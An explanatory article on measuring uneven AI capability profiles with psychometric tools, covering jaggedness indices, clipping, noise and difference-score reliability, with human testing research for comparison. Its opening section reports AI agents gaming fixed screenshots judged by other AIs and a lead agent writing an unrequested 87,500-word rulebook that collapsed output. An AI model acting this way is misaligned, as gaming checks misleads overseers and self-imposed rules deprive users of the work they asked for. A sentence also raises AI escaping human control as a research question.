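# Measuring the unevenness of AI capability profiles and what it implies for deployment risk

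## What an uneven capability profile is

An AI model's capability profile is its set of scores on different tasks or abilities, placed on a common scale. Current models have uneven profiles, doing expert work on some tasks and falling well short of people on others. AI researchers usually call this jaggedness. Psychologists have long studied similar profiles in people, whose scores also vary across a battery of tests. Their methods are an obvious starting point for measuring how uneven a model's profile is and judging whether that unevenness makes the model riskier to use.

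Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a recent example. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tried the model before its release and described the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked it to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task he could find no public instructions for. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games, without help and on the first try. When he told it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the model with solving two open problems in theoretical physics,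 but finds it not noticeably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

The weak spots are harder to describe than they used to be. Mollick writes that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had the model turn a famously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, into a website, and he found no major mistakes when he checked it. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Each fix took minutes, but Mollick had to point out every problem himself.

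新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, covers a larger project of Mollick's in which teams of Fable agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Some were poor and some repeated each other, so he told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They turned polishing into a contest in which a new version had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, with AI judges voting. The teams began to touch up those 12 views, so the lead agent banned the practice and wrote stricter rules. By the next morning the rulebook, which nobody had requested, had 84 sections. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and output had dropped from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. A research paper similarly grew to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with further analysis and deleted nothing. 新智元 reports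 Mollick's view that knowing when your own work falls short is a large part of being an expert, and that AI is especially prone to jaggedness there.

This is one user's account of tasks he picked himself, judged against his sense of what students and experts can do. He admits that he could not always tell a weakness in the model from a failure to say what he wanted, and the rulebook task did begin with a vague instruction. Still, the account is a useful warning to anyone trying to measure unevenness. A test made of questions with right answers would credit the model for the skills behind the keyboard games, but would probably not penalize it for the problems with the rulebook.

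### From test scores to a profile

Most numbers about AI ability come from benchmarks, each a collection of test items meant to evaluate one capability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, gives the example of GSM-8K, a set of more than eight thousand primary-school word problems. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the fraction of items it gets right.

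Accuracies on different benchmarks are not directly comparable, since 80% may be a poor result on an easy test and a good one on a hard test. The usual solution is to compare the model with a human baseline, a group of typical adults or experts. The model's z-score on a test is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person's score lies from the mean). A z-score of +1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the group's average.

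| Test | Model's score | Human mean | Human standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 60 | 15 | +2 |
| Programming | 70 | 50 | 20 | +1 |
| Reading charts | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 70 | 80 | 10 | −1 |

The model's raw score is higher on charts than on programming, but programming is the stronger result because the average person scores only 50 on that test.

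Such a profile has a level, a scatter and a shape. The level, which psychometricians also call elevation, is the average of the z-scores, here +0.5. The scatter is how far the scores spread around that average. The four scores lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 away from +0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.12. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a "jaggedness index" that measures this kind of scatter. The shape is the pattern of high and low scores across the tests that remains after removing level and scatter.

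Each can change while the others stay the same. Adding 1 to every z-score changes only the level, and halving every score's distance from the average changes only the scatter. Swapping the z-scores for mathematics and scheduling, so that the model becomes good at scheduling and bad at mathematics, leaves both level and scatter unchanged. A hospital that wants the model to draw up staff rotas would care a great deal about this swap, but couldn't detect it from either number.

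### Domains, items and runs

Writers use "jagged" for several patterns that need different evidence. Often they mean differences between domains, as in the table. For example, *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models improved strongly on general creativity but seemed to level off on scientific creativity, while Anthropic's models did better on scientific creativity than on general creativity. Individual models also did especially well in particular scientific subfields.

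Other writers mean differences in performance between similar-looking items, which can occur within a single domain. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, starts from the observation that a model can be excellent on one prompt and confidently wrong on another after a small change in wording. Mitchell's example in The Yale Review comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to ordinary word problems. One problem, about a boy who picks kiwis over three days, added that five of them were a bit smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) also uses "jagged" in this sense, for strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. It makes the fair point that the word is only a description until someone knows which intermediate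 steps a task requires and whether the system carries them out.

A model's results can also differ between repeated runs of the same item. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it commonly picks at random among the likely ones, so the model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. If each question is asked once, there is a 42% chance that the model gets one right and the other wrong. Someone with only that result might report a strength and a weakness, even though the model's success rate is the same on both questions.

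From here on, unevenness means differences in performance between domains and between similar-looking items. Variation between runs is noise that a measure of either kind of unevenness has to separate out.

Differences between domains and differences between items need not occur together. One model might score 80% in each of four domains, equally far above the human mean in all of them, but fail on questions that look no harder than the rest. Its profile is flat, with zero scatter across domains. Another might fail every chart-reading question and almost nothing else. Its scatter is large, but a user would find the weakness within an afternoon. The flat model seems more likely to fail when a user doesn't expect it.

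### Uneven compared with whom

People have uneven profiles too, which is why Morris and colleagues use a whole population as their baseline. On their definition, a model is smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the typical human pattern, and jagged to the extent that they differ from it. They therefore call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept".

An imaginary person who scores the human mean on every test has a flat profile, because subtracting the mean leaves a zero on each one, but real people's profiles are uneven. If every pair of N tests correlates at r in the population, the expected variance within one person's profile is (1 − r)(N − 1)/N. With four tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.375, and its square root, about 0.6, is a reasonable figure for an ordinary person's scatter. The invented model's scatter of 1.12 is nearly double that, and this comparison,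 rather than the distance from zero, would justify calling the model unusually uneven.

The profile also depends on which people the model is compared with. If professional mathematicians who average 90 with a standard deviation of 5 replace the adults in the mathematics row, the model's z-score there drops from +2 to 0. The scatter of the whole profile falls from 1.12 to about 0.71, even though the model's answers are the same.

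Many writers find the shape of AI's capability profile stranger than the amount of scatter in it. Mitchell writes that in people, one kind of skill often predicts ability at similar skills, but in AI it does not. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, has drawn a similar contrast with the human brain. Many institutions rely on this regularity in people. A bar exam, for example, works as a filter partly because someone who passes it can almost certainly also read a letter and count its pages, so the exam's designers never had to check. In *On Jaggedness* (2026), Dominic Coey worries that although people are jagged relative to each other, AI may be jagged in an alien way that our institutions were not built to handle. Correlations among AI models' test scores are direct evidence on whether their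 skills really are so loosely connected.

### Where the terms come from

The idea is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that natural selection has had a very long time to perfect seeing and moving, so they feel effortless to us and are hard to reverse-engineer, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan regards it as a statement about which problems AI researchers consider worth working on, rather than a law about what is hard for machines.

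The term "jagged" entered use in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and seven colleagues published an experiment with management consultants. They described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. In *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) recounts the exchange that followed. Mollick pointed to the earlier paper within three minutes, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it after all. O'Toole thinks the paper probably did inspire him.

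The two phrases differ slightly in meaning. The 2023 definition compares tasks that look equally hard, whereas Karpathy's post, *Jagged Intelligence*, contrasts complex mathematics with things a child can do, such as saying whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, playing noughts and crosses, and counting the letter r in "barrier" (ChatGPT-4o found two). That contrast is closer to Moravec. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy says that human intelligence is also jagged, in its own way, and that models are strongest near domains where a computer can check the answer, since developers can train them there by automatically rewarding correct results. That explanation, if right, fits what Mollick found a year later, because there is no automatic check for whether a website is joyless.

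It is less clear whether models' capabilities are becoming more even. Coey wrote in May 2026 that every model so far had made basic mistakes on some tasks, and that the gap between best and worst performance was growing because the best kept improving. Six months later, Mollick's complaints were about taste and judgment. Neither gives a count, and someone would have to measure the same thing on successive models to settle the question.

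### Measurement and harm

Whether unevenness can be measured well is a separate question from whether the measure predicts harm. A good measure would give similar results on a second run or with a different but equally sensible set of tests, and it would not depend on an arbitrary choice of human baseline. The relevant harms are surprising failures, where a system fails a task that its user expected it to pass, and misplaced trust, where people rely on a system when it is likely to be wrong or do not rely on it when it is likely to be right.

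An accurate index of unevenness might not predict harm. A pocket calculator has an extremely uneven profile, which anyone could measure precisely, but its failures surprise hardly anyone because everyone knows what it is for. Gans argues that the trouble with AI comes from unevenness combined with opacity. Users do not know where the system is unreliable, and if they did, they would use it selectively and benefit from it. A badly made index might also fail to predict harm, even if unevenness is dangerous.

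Other things equal, a model with higher average ability fails less often, so an index of unevenness that merely tracked average ability would appear to predict failures while adding nothing to the average score. Psychologists call the predictive power that a new measure adds to a simpler one its incremental validity. An index of unevenness needs incremental validity to be of much use in deciding where to deploy a model.

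It is also unclear whether unevenness raises or lowers risk. Coey notes that the best performance matters most when one success is enough, as with a proof that is easy to check, and the worst performance matters most when a single mistake can be catastrophic. Morris and colleagues expect that a model's impressive strengths may lead users to overestimate its worst performance and trust it too much. But they also suggest that a very uneven system might pose less risk of escaping human control than an even one, since it would still need people to cover its gaps. They leave the relationship between their metrics and real-world risks to future empirical research.

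## Turning a profile into a number

Testing whether uneven models do more harm requires a number for how uneven each model is. A measure of spread is the natural choice, and Morris and colleagues used one. But any such measure also depends on things unrelated to the model, such as how many questions each test contains and which people supplied the human scores. Most of these effects are easy to calculate by hand, and some are large.

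### Level, scatter and shape

Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, credits the psychologist Raymond Cattell with first splitting a profile into level, scatter and shape, in 1949. Cronbach and Gleser (1952), in *Similarity between persons and related problems of profile analysis report No. 2*, took up the problem of comparing two people's profiles, and their article of the following year contains the definitions that later researchers mostly use. Barrett (2003), in *Person-Target Profiling*, writes them out as formulas. For a profile of N z-scores, z₁ to z_N:

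- Level: m = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N
- Scatter: S = √[(z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²]
- Shape: sᵢ = (zᵢ − m) / S, for each task i

The three parts together contain everything in the profile, because m + S × sᵢ gives back the original score on task i.

The invented model from the earlier example has z-scores of +2 in mathematics, +1 in programming, 0 in reading charts and −1 in scheduling. We now add a fifth task, translation, on which it scores +0.5.

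| Task | z-score | Distance from level | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.67 |
| Programming | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.22 |
| Translation | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading charts | 0 | −0.5 | −0.22 |
| Scheduling | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.67 |

The level is 0.5. The squared distances add up to 5, so the scatter is √5, or about 2.24. The standard deviation is only 1.0 because it divides by the number of tests before taking the root, which Cronbach and Gleser did not do. Their scatter equals the standard deviation times √N, so it doubles when the number of tests grows from five to twenty and the standard deviation stays the same. The standard deviation is therefore better for comparing models that took different numbers of tests.

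Budescu uses a cruder definition of shape, the rank order of the scores. This gives a short, well-defined list of 120 possible shapes for five tasks, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. A model scoring 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and −1 would have the same shape as the one in the table, although it has a single serious weakness and the other model's scores decline steadily.

The three parts also show what different comparisons between profiles leave out. The squared distance between two profiles is the sum of the squared differences on each task, and it splits into a term for each part:

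D² = N(m₁ − m₂)² + (S₁ − S₂)² + 2S₁S₂(1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between the two profiles. When mathematics and scheduling swap scores, the first two terms are zero and r is −0.8. The third term is therefore 2 × 5 × 1.8 = 18, all of it due to shape.

Correlation compares only the shapes of two profiles, ignoring differences in level and spread. Barrett gives an example of two twelve-scale personality profiles that correlate at 0.99 but differ visibly in both. Their intraclass correlation, which penalizes those differences, is 0.35. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) describes the same problem in a proposed test of whether an AI system's profile is stable under changed conditions. If every score fell by half, say from 80, 75, 70 and 85 to 40, 37.5, 35 and 42.5, the correlation with the original profile would still be perfect. The proposal therefore pairs the correlation with the ratio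 of the new average score to the old.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues build their index in four steps, starting with the choice of tasks. They suggest three kinds of list. The first covers cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, and psychologists recognize ten to twenty broad ones. The second covers practical skills and can be very long. The US government's occupational database has 232 work activities, and the European Commission's has about 14,000 skills. The third covers what people use AI for, and would change as use changes.

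The second step is to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of human scores on each task. The third is to convert the model's score x to a z-score and clip it, so that any value above a limit C becomes C and any value below −C becomes −C:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ))

The example value is C = 3. The paper acknowledges that a limit like this is somewhat arbitrary and suggests tying it to a human percentile. In a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the 99.9th is 3.1.

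The last step is to take the standard deviation of the clipped scores across tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[((z′₁ − z̄′)² + … + (z′_N − z̄′)²) / N]

J is 0 when the gap between the model and people has the same size and direction on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, only when the gap is at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the other half.

The paper's example uses two Google models from 2025 and two tests. AIME 2025 is an invitational mathematics competition for strong American secondary-school students, with a top score of 15. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids.

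| Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | +0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a level of 0.49, and both of its scores lie 1.50 from that level, so its J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has a level of 1.38 and a J of 0.91. Morris and colleagues read the −0.60 change in J as a sign that Gemini was becoming smoother, because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics.

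With two tasks, J is half the gap between them. The numbers are meant to illustrate the method, not as estimates of how uneven either model was.

Even as an illustration, the example is flawed because J can be well above zero for a model with the same raw score on both tests. A model that answered every question correctly would have a z-score of 2.50 on AIME but 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, where 100% is fewer human standard deviations above the mean. Its J would be 0.47, and a model that got every question wrong would have a J of 0.52. Both values are about half of Gemini 3 Pro's.

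Score ceilings also affect the trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the maximum score in mathematics, so its successors could gain at most 0.51 there, compared with 2.59 in visual reasoning. Almost any large improvement would therefore have narrowed the gap. Scores this close to the maximum can't show whether Gemini's underlying mathematical ability also grew more slowly.

### What clipping does

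Clipping matters on tests with more headroom. Suppose a model has unclipped z-scores of 6 and 1, which have a standard deviation of 2.5. With C = 3, the 6 becomes a 3 and J is 1.0. With the percentile-based limits, J would be 0.65 (C = 2.3) or 1.05 (C = 3.1).

Clipping limits how much one extreme score can raise the measure of unevenness. If a model matches the human mean on nine tasks and scores 30 standard deviations above it on the tenth, perhaps because the tenth is multiplying large numbers, the unclipped standard deviation of its scores is 9, which reflects little besides the multiplication score. Clipping the scores at 3 reduces it to 0.9. This is reasonable for many purposes, because it often makes no difference whether a model is 6 or 30 standard deviations better than people at a task.

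Clipping makes strong models look even. Once a model reaches the limit C on every task, its clipped scores are all equal and J is 0, however much its raw scores differ. J can also fall while the raw scores become less even. If a model's two scores rise from 3 and 1 to 6 and 3, their standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 1.5, but J falls from 1.0 to 0.

Clipping keeps a weakness visible among strengths. If nine tasks are at or above the limit and the tenth is at −1, J is 1.2. The clipped index is therefore more useful for finding tasks on which a generally strong model falls short of people than for describing how its strengths differ. The first use is probably more relevant to failures. But J would be 0 for a model that works at six standard deviations above experts on some tasks and three on the rest, and a user who has seen the stronger work may expect it everywhere and be surprised by the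 weaker work.

### How much of the spread is noise

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with a sample of people, says that every score depends partly on luck because results vary between runs, especially on tasks with many steps. The choice of questions adds more luck, since a model may happen to know the answers to the ones on the test.

In an average, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. In a standard deviation they do not, because squaring makes them all positive. If the scores have a standard error of e, and no clipping interferes, the expected value of J² is

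true J² + e²(N − 1)/N

Suppose a model's true standing is the same on ten tasks, each measured with a standard error of 0.4. The second term is then 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.144, so this perfectly even model would typically get a J of about 0.38, the square root of 0.144. If the true value of J were 0.5, the typical result would be about 0.63.

A standard error of 0.4 is realistic. A model with an 88% chance of solving each problem on a 15-question AIME paper would have a standard error of about 1.26 questions, or 0.36 of the human standard deviation in the worked example. Short tests inflate J, so a developer could make a model look smoother just by testing it on more questions than its rivals.

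Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, measured how large the effect can be in practice. They had twelve models play over 40,000 matches of computer-generated betting games with cards, using 50 different games. Some models were stronger overall, and some did better in particular games than their overall strength would suggest. Before any correction, the variance of the second kind was 0.62 times that of the first. After the researchers subtracted the estimated sampling noise it was 0.34 times, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.54. Nearly half of the apparent unevenness was noise. (One very weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, inflates the differences in overall strength. Without it the corrected ratio is 0.65, though the interval then runs from 0.14 to 1.31.)

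They also built a corrected measure of jaggedness between similar games. They described each game by five properties, such as how much information is private and how much the best move depends on later play. They then predicted a model's strength in each game from a smooth trend fitted to the other 49. The measure is the standard deviation of the prediction errors, with the sampling variance subtracted. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.35 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.17, while the leading models in the tournament's April round scored between 0.08 and 0.12. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, joined in September but mostly met only one opponent per game, so their values are less certain.

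This measure comes closer than J to capturing the unevenness that might surprise someone, because it picks out games where a model does unexpectedly well or badly given what the games are like. But the two most jagged models also finished last and second to last in the tournament, so it is hard to tell from these results alone whether a high value indicates anything beyond a weak model.

Using more questions costs more but reduces the noise. Four times as many questions halve the part of the standard error that comes from sampling questions, and sixteen times as many would cut it from 0.4 to 0.1, which would lower the false J of an even model to 0.09. Models, unlike children, can take a test that long. Rerunning the same questions helps less, because it averages out the differences between runs but not the error from which questions were chosen.

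### Which tasks and which people

Adding more questions per task doesn't help with the choice of tasks. If an evaluator merges mathematics and scheduling in the five-task example into one category, "quantitative planning", the +2 and the −1 average out to about +0.5, and J drops from 1.0 to about 0.35. Morris and colleagues likewise warn that too few categories can conceal spikes and dips, while too many are unwieldy.

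Even a sensible list is only a sample of the tasks an evaluator could have chosen. If a model's true standard deviation over a large pool of tasks is 1.0, and its scores are roughly normally distributed, J has a standard error of about 0.2 when calculated from ten randomly chosen tasks and about 0.1 from fifty. Real benchmarks are not random samples, because researchers tend to test abilities that interest them or that they expect models to lack. No formula gives the size of the resulting bias.

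J also gives every task equal weight, which is a choice. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 304 models in Chinese on 22 dimensions of ability and ranked them under three sets of weights, which favoured language, professional fields and reasoning respectively. The average model's rank moved by up to 11.4 places. Gemini 3 Pro came first under the general weights and twelfth when reasoning and mathematics counted for half. These rankings use average scores, but a weighted index of unevenness would also depend on its weights.

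The human baseline can matter more than any of this. In the Gemini example, the human AIME scores come from people who had qualified for a difficult competition, while the ARC-AGI-1 scores come from ordinary people. So the +1.99 compares a model with experts, while the −1.02 compares it with typical adults. If typical adults averaged half a question on AIME with a standard deviation of one question (invented but not absurd figures), both Gemini models would be more than twelve standard deviations above that average. With those scores clipped at 3, their J values would be 2.01 and 1.26 instead of 1.50 and 0.91.

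The right baseline depends on the purpose. An employer deciding whether to replace a specialist with a model would want an expert baseline throughout. A baseline of typical adults seems better for studying what surprises the public. A mixture of the two is the hardest to interpret, because the index then partly measures how experts differ from everybody else.

The human standard deviation also causes problems on tasks that nearly everyone can do. If people average 98% on a letter-counting test with a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that scores 94% has a z-score of −4, clipped to −3. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but got a z-score of −1.02, so the index would treat letter counting as by far the greater weakness. That may be right as a measure of how strange the model would look next to a person, but it is a poor guide to how often the model fails. If everyone scores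 100%, the standard deviation is 0 and the z-score is undefined.

### The reliability of a difference

Calling mathematics a model's strength and chart reading its weakness makes a claim about the difference between two scores. Such differences are often much less reliable than the scores themselves.

Classical test theory treats each score as the sum of a true score and a random error. Score reliability is the share of the variance between test-takers that comes from true scores. Take two tests, each with a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.90, so that each has 0.90 of true variance and 0.10 of error variance. Let them correlate at 0.80. The variance of the difference between the scores is then

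1 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.40

The errors on the two tests are independent, so their variances add up to 0.20. The difference between the scores has a total variance of 0.40, so only the other 0.20 reflects true differences, and the reliability of the difference is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. Half of the variation in who is better at which test is noise, although both tests are good.

If two tests have equal variances, the difference between their scores has a reliability of (ρ − r)/(1 − r), where ρ is the tests' average reliability and r is the correlation between them. Subtracting one score from the other removes what the tests have in common, which is mostly real ability, and keeps all of the error. With ρ at 0.90, the difference has a reliability of 0.86 if the tests correlate at 0.30, and zero if they correlate at 0.90.

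When the variances V₁ and V₂ are unequal, the formula becomes

(V₁ρ₁ + V₂ρ₂ − 2c) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2c)

where c is the covariance, r√(V₁V₂). An exercise from ShareStats, a collection of statistics questions, applies it to a test of assertiveness given before and after a training course. The variances are 8 and 7, the reliabilities 0.75 and 0.80, and the correlation 0.65. The reliability of the change is 0.355.

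The same pattern appears in professional tests. *Difference score reliabilities within the RIAS-2 and WISC-V* uses the technical manuals of these two well-known intelligence tests. Reliabilities for differences between composite scores, which each combine several subtests, generally range from 0.36 to 0.87 on the WISC-V, a test for children, and from 0.23 to 0.95 on the RIAS-2. Even in carefully developed tests, then, some comparisons are trustworthy and others are mostly error.

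The expected variance within one person's whole profile is (1 − r)(N − 1)/N. If every test has reliability ρ, the part due to true scores is (ρ − r)(N − 1)/N, so the true-score share is again (ρ − r)/(1 − r). With reliabilities of 0.90 and correlations of 0.80, half of the average J² would be noise before clipping. Researchers can also estimate the true-score share from data. Bulut and Desjardins, in *Profile Analysis of Multivariate Data*, describe a method that compares the true and observed deviations of scores from each person's average.

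For a given benchmark reliability, differences between a model's scores become less reliable as the benchmarks correlate more strongly across models. Correlations will be high in a set that runs from very weak to very strong models, because the strong ones do better on almost everything. Only extremely reliable benchmarks can then support claims about a model's relative strengths. If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.98 and correlate at 0.95, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.60.

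### Other measures of spread

The standard deviation is one option among several. The median absolute deviation, which Morris and colleagues mention as an alternative to clipping, is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The range is the highest score minus the lowest. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Each behaves differently on these four invented profiles:

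| z-scores on five tasks | Standard deviation | Median absolute deviation | Range | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5, 0, −1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.00 |
| −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −3 | 1.60 | 0 | 4 | 8.00 |
| 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 | 1.41 | 1 | 4 | −1.41 |

The median absolute deviation is a poor choice for anyone worried about rare, severe failures because it resists outliers, though this is usually an advantage in statistics. In the third profile, the outlier is the one task on which the model does very badly, and the measure is 0. It would still be 0 if the model did equally badly on a second task.

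The range does reflect the bad task, but it uses only the top and bottom scores, so it cannot distinguish the third profile from the fourth, in which performance falls steadily. It also grows with the number of tasks. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the expected range is 3.1 with ten tasks and 4.5 with fifty. The top and bottom scores also tend to be the ones most affected by luck.

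The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, which is meant to remove the influence of the average score. *Intra-Individual Variability Across Fluid Cognition Can Reveal Qualitatively Different Cognitive Styles*, a study of ageing, explains that groups with higher average scores often have larger variances, which can distort comparisons between age groups.

The correction makes little sense for z-scores, whose mean can be zero or negative. Nguyen and Chang (2025), in *Intraindividual standard deviation vs. Coefficient of variation*, use T-scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference group. On that scale, the first profile in the table becomes 70, 60, 55, 50 and 40. Its coefficient of variation falls from 2.00 to 0.18 because the position of zero has changed, even though the abilities are the same.

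Fang and colleagues apply the coefficient to benchmark scores between 0 and 1, adjusted for the difficulty of each dimension. They add 0.1 to the mean before dividing, because a mean near zero would otherwise give a very weak model an enormous coefficient. If two models' scores both have a standard deviation of 0.10, but one model averages 0.80 and the other 0.30, their values are 0.11 and 0.25. The weaker model is therefore rated more than twice as uneven. An index like this would probably predict failures fairly well, simply because it partly measures average ability. Fang and colleagues call it a descriptive diagnostic and accept that the range or the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, could serve as well.

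All of these measures discard shape. The first two profiles in the table, which list mathematics first and scheduling last, match in every column even though they are mirror images. Davenport and Davison's *Quantification of Profiles* describes a way to keep that information when there is a particular outcome to predict. Each score is given a weight for how much it contributes to the outcome, and the method then calculates the covariance between those weights and a person's scores. For a hospital that needs staff rotas, all the weight would go on scheduling. The first model would get −0.3 and its mirror image +0.3, although J is 1.0 for both.

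## What score scatter has predicted in people

For decades, school psychologists have given children batteries of short tests, and many search the profile of scores for clues about how to teach each child. When researchers compared those profiles with school results and later retests, they found scatter close to useless. Scatter has been more useful in research on ageing, where people with more uneven scores are more likely to develop dementia, though a low memory score may explain most of that link.

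### Predicting reading and mathematics

Much of the school research uses the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, or WISC. Its third edition, published in 1991, has ten mandatory subtests, including vocabulary, arithmetic and copying patterns with blocks, which together give a full-scale IQ. The psychologist Alan Kaufman popularized a method for interpreting differences among the subtest scores. The examiner starts with the IQ but, if the subtest scores vary a lot, treats it as only a summary of diverse abilities and examines the subtests. Scores well above or below the child's own average count as strengths and weaknesses. The examiner then looks for an ability that several of the high or low subtests share, and recommends teaching suited to that strength or weakness.

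This only makes sense if the profile predicts something about schoolwork that the IQ does not. Watkins and Glutting (2000), in *Incremental validity of WISC-III profile elevation, scatter, and shape information*, tested this with 1,118 typical pupils and 538 exceptional ones, mostly children in special education. They predicted reading and mathematics scores from level, then added scatter, then shape. Level explained 52% to 56% of the variance in achievement among typical pupils (correlations of 0.72 to 0.75) and 13% to 37% among exceptional pupils (0.36 to 0.61). Scatter did not improve the predictions. Shape explained a further 5% to 8% of the variance, nearly all of it through two patterns. Children with relatively high verbal scores did better in both subjects, and children with relatively low arithmetic scores did worse in mathematics.

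A teacher could probably have guessed both patterns, but they help explain why scatter failed. Scatter ignores which scores are high and which are low, and here that was the useful information.

Scatter did not make IQ a significantly worse predictor of reading and mathematics in three samples of children, although many psychologists believed that an IQ calculated from very uneven scores was hardly interpretable. *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability* tested this belief in samples of 412, 460 and 136 children. It matched children whose scores varied significantly with children of the same IQ, age, sex and ethnicity whose scores did not. IQ predicted reading and mathematics in every sample. Adding variability did not significantly improve the prediction, and neither did adding its interaction with IQ, which would have shown whether IQ predicted less well for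 children with uneven scores. Reading and mathematics tests measure broad outcomes, though, and the result could be different for a job that depends on one narrow skill.

### Whether the profile lasts

A teaching plan based on a child's weakness assumes that the weakness will still be there next year. For *Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite*, Watkins and Canivez (2004) asked 2,000 American school psychologists for the records of children they had tested twice. They got complete scores for 579 children, nearly all in special education, whose tests were 2.8 years apart on average. Using Kaufman's published rules, they classified each child as strong, weak or average on 66 abilities, 12 based on single subtests and 54 on combinations of subtests. They measured how well the classifications from the two tests agreed with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the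 agreement expected by chance.

The median kappa was 0.02 for the single subtests and −0.01 for the combinations. The highest was 0.14, and agreement below 0.40 counts as poor. A crude measure of scatter, whether the gap between a child's highest and lowest subtest scores was large, also had low agreement. Its kappas were between −0.015 and 0.099 for four groups of subtests, so a child with an unusually uneven profile was barely more likely than other children to have one three years later.

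The children's overall IQ was far more stable. Canivez and Watkins studied 667 pupils from the same collection of records and found that full-scale IQs from the two testings correlated at 0.91. Sorting children by whether their IQ was below 70 gave a kappa of 0.52, so the low values for strengths and weaknesses are not just a result of turning scores into categories. An earlier study of 303 randomly selected children, using the previous edition of the test, also found near-chance agreement in strengths and weaknesses, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to special education.

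Measurement error on the day of the test is probably not the whole explanation. *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses* (De Jong, 2023) splits the variance of each subtest in the Dutch fifth edition into its sources. Its figures imply an average reliability of 0.85 and an average correlation between subtests of 0.37. With those values, the difference-score formula attributes about three-quarters of the variance within a child's profile to true scores rather than measurement error. If the third edition was similar, most of the variation in a profile reflected real differences on the day of the test, but those differences did not last.

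Kaufman had already pointed out that children's abilities may really change over three years. Watkins and Canivez reply that the 66 children retested within two years showed no better agreement, and that average IQs stayed the same. But 66 children is a small group, and the stable IQs are weak evidence because a child can improve at one thing and fall behind at another without changing the average. Still, it makes little difference to a teacher whether a weakness was never there or has gone by the time the teaching plan takes effect.

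### How common strengths and weaknesses are

The children in the retest study averaged six or seven strengths and weaknesses each. With 66 abilities to check, an examiner will nearly always find at least one. In *Myth of the Master Detective*, Macmann and Barnett (1997) simulated children's scores from the test's published reliabilities. At least one combination of subtests came out as a significant strength or weakness in 62.4% of cases.

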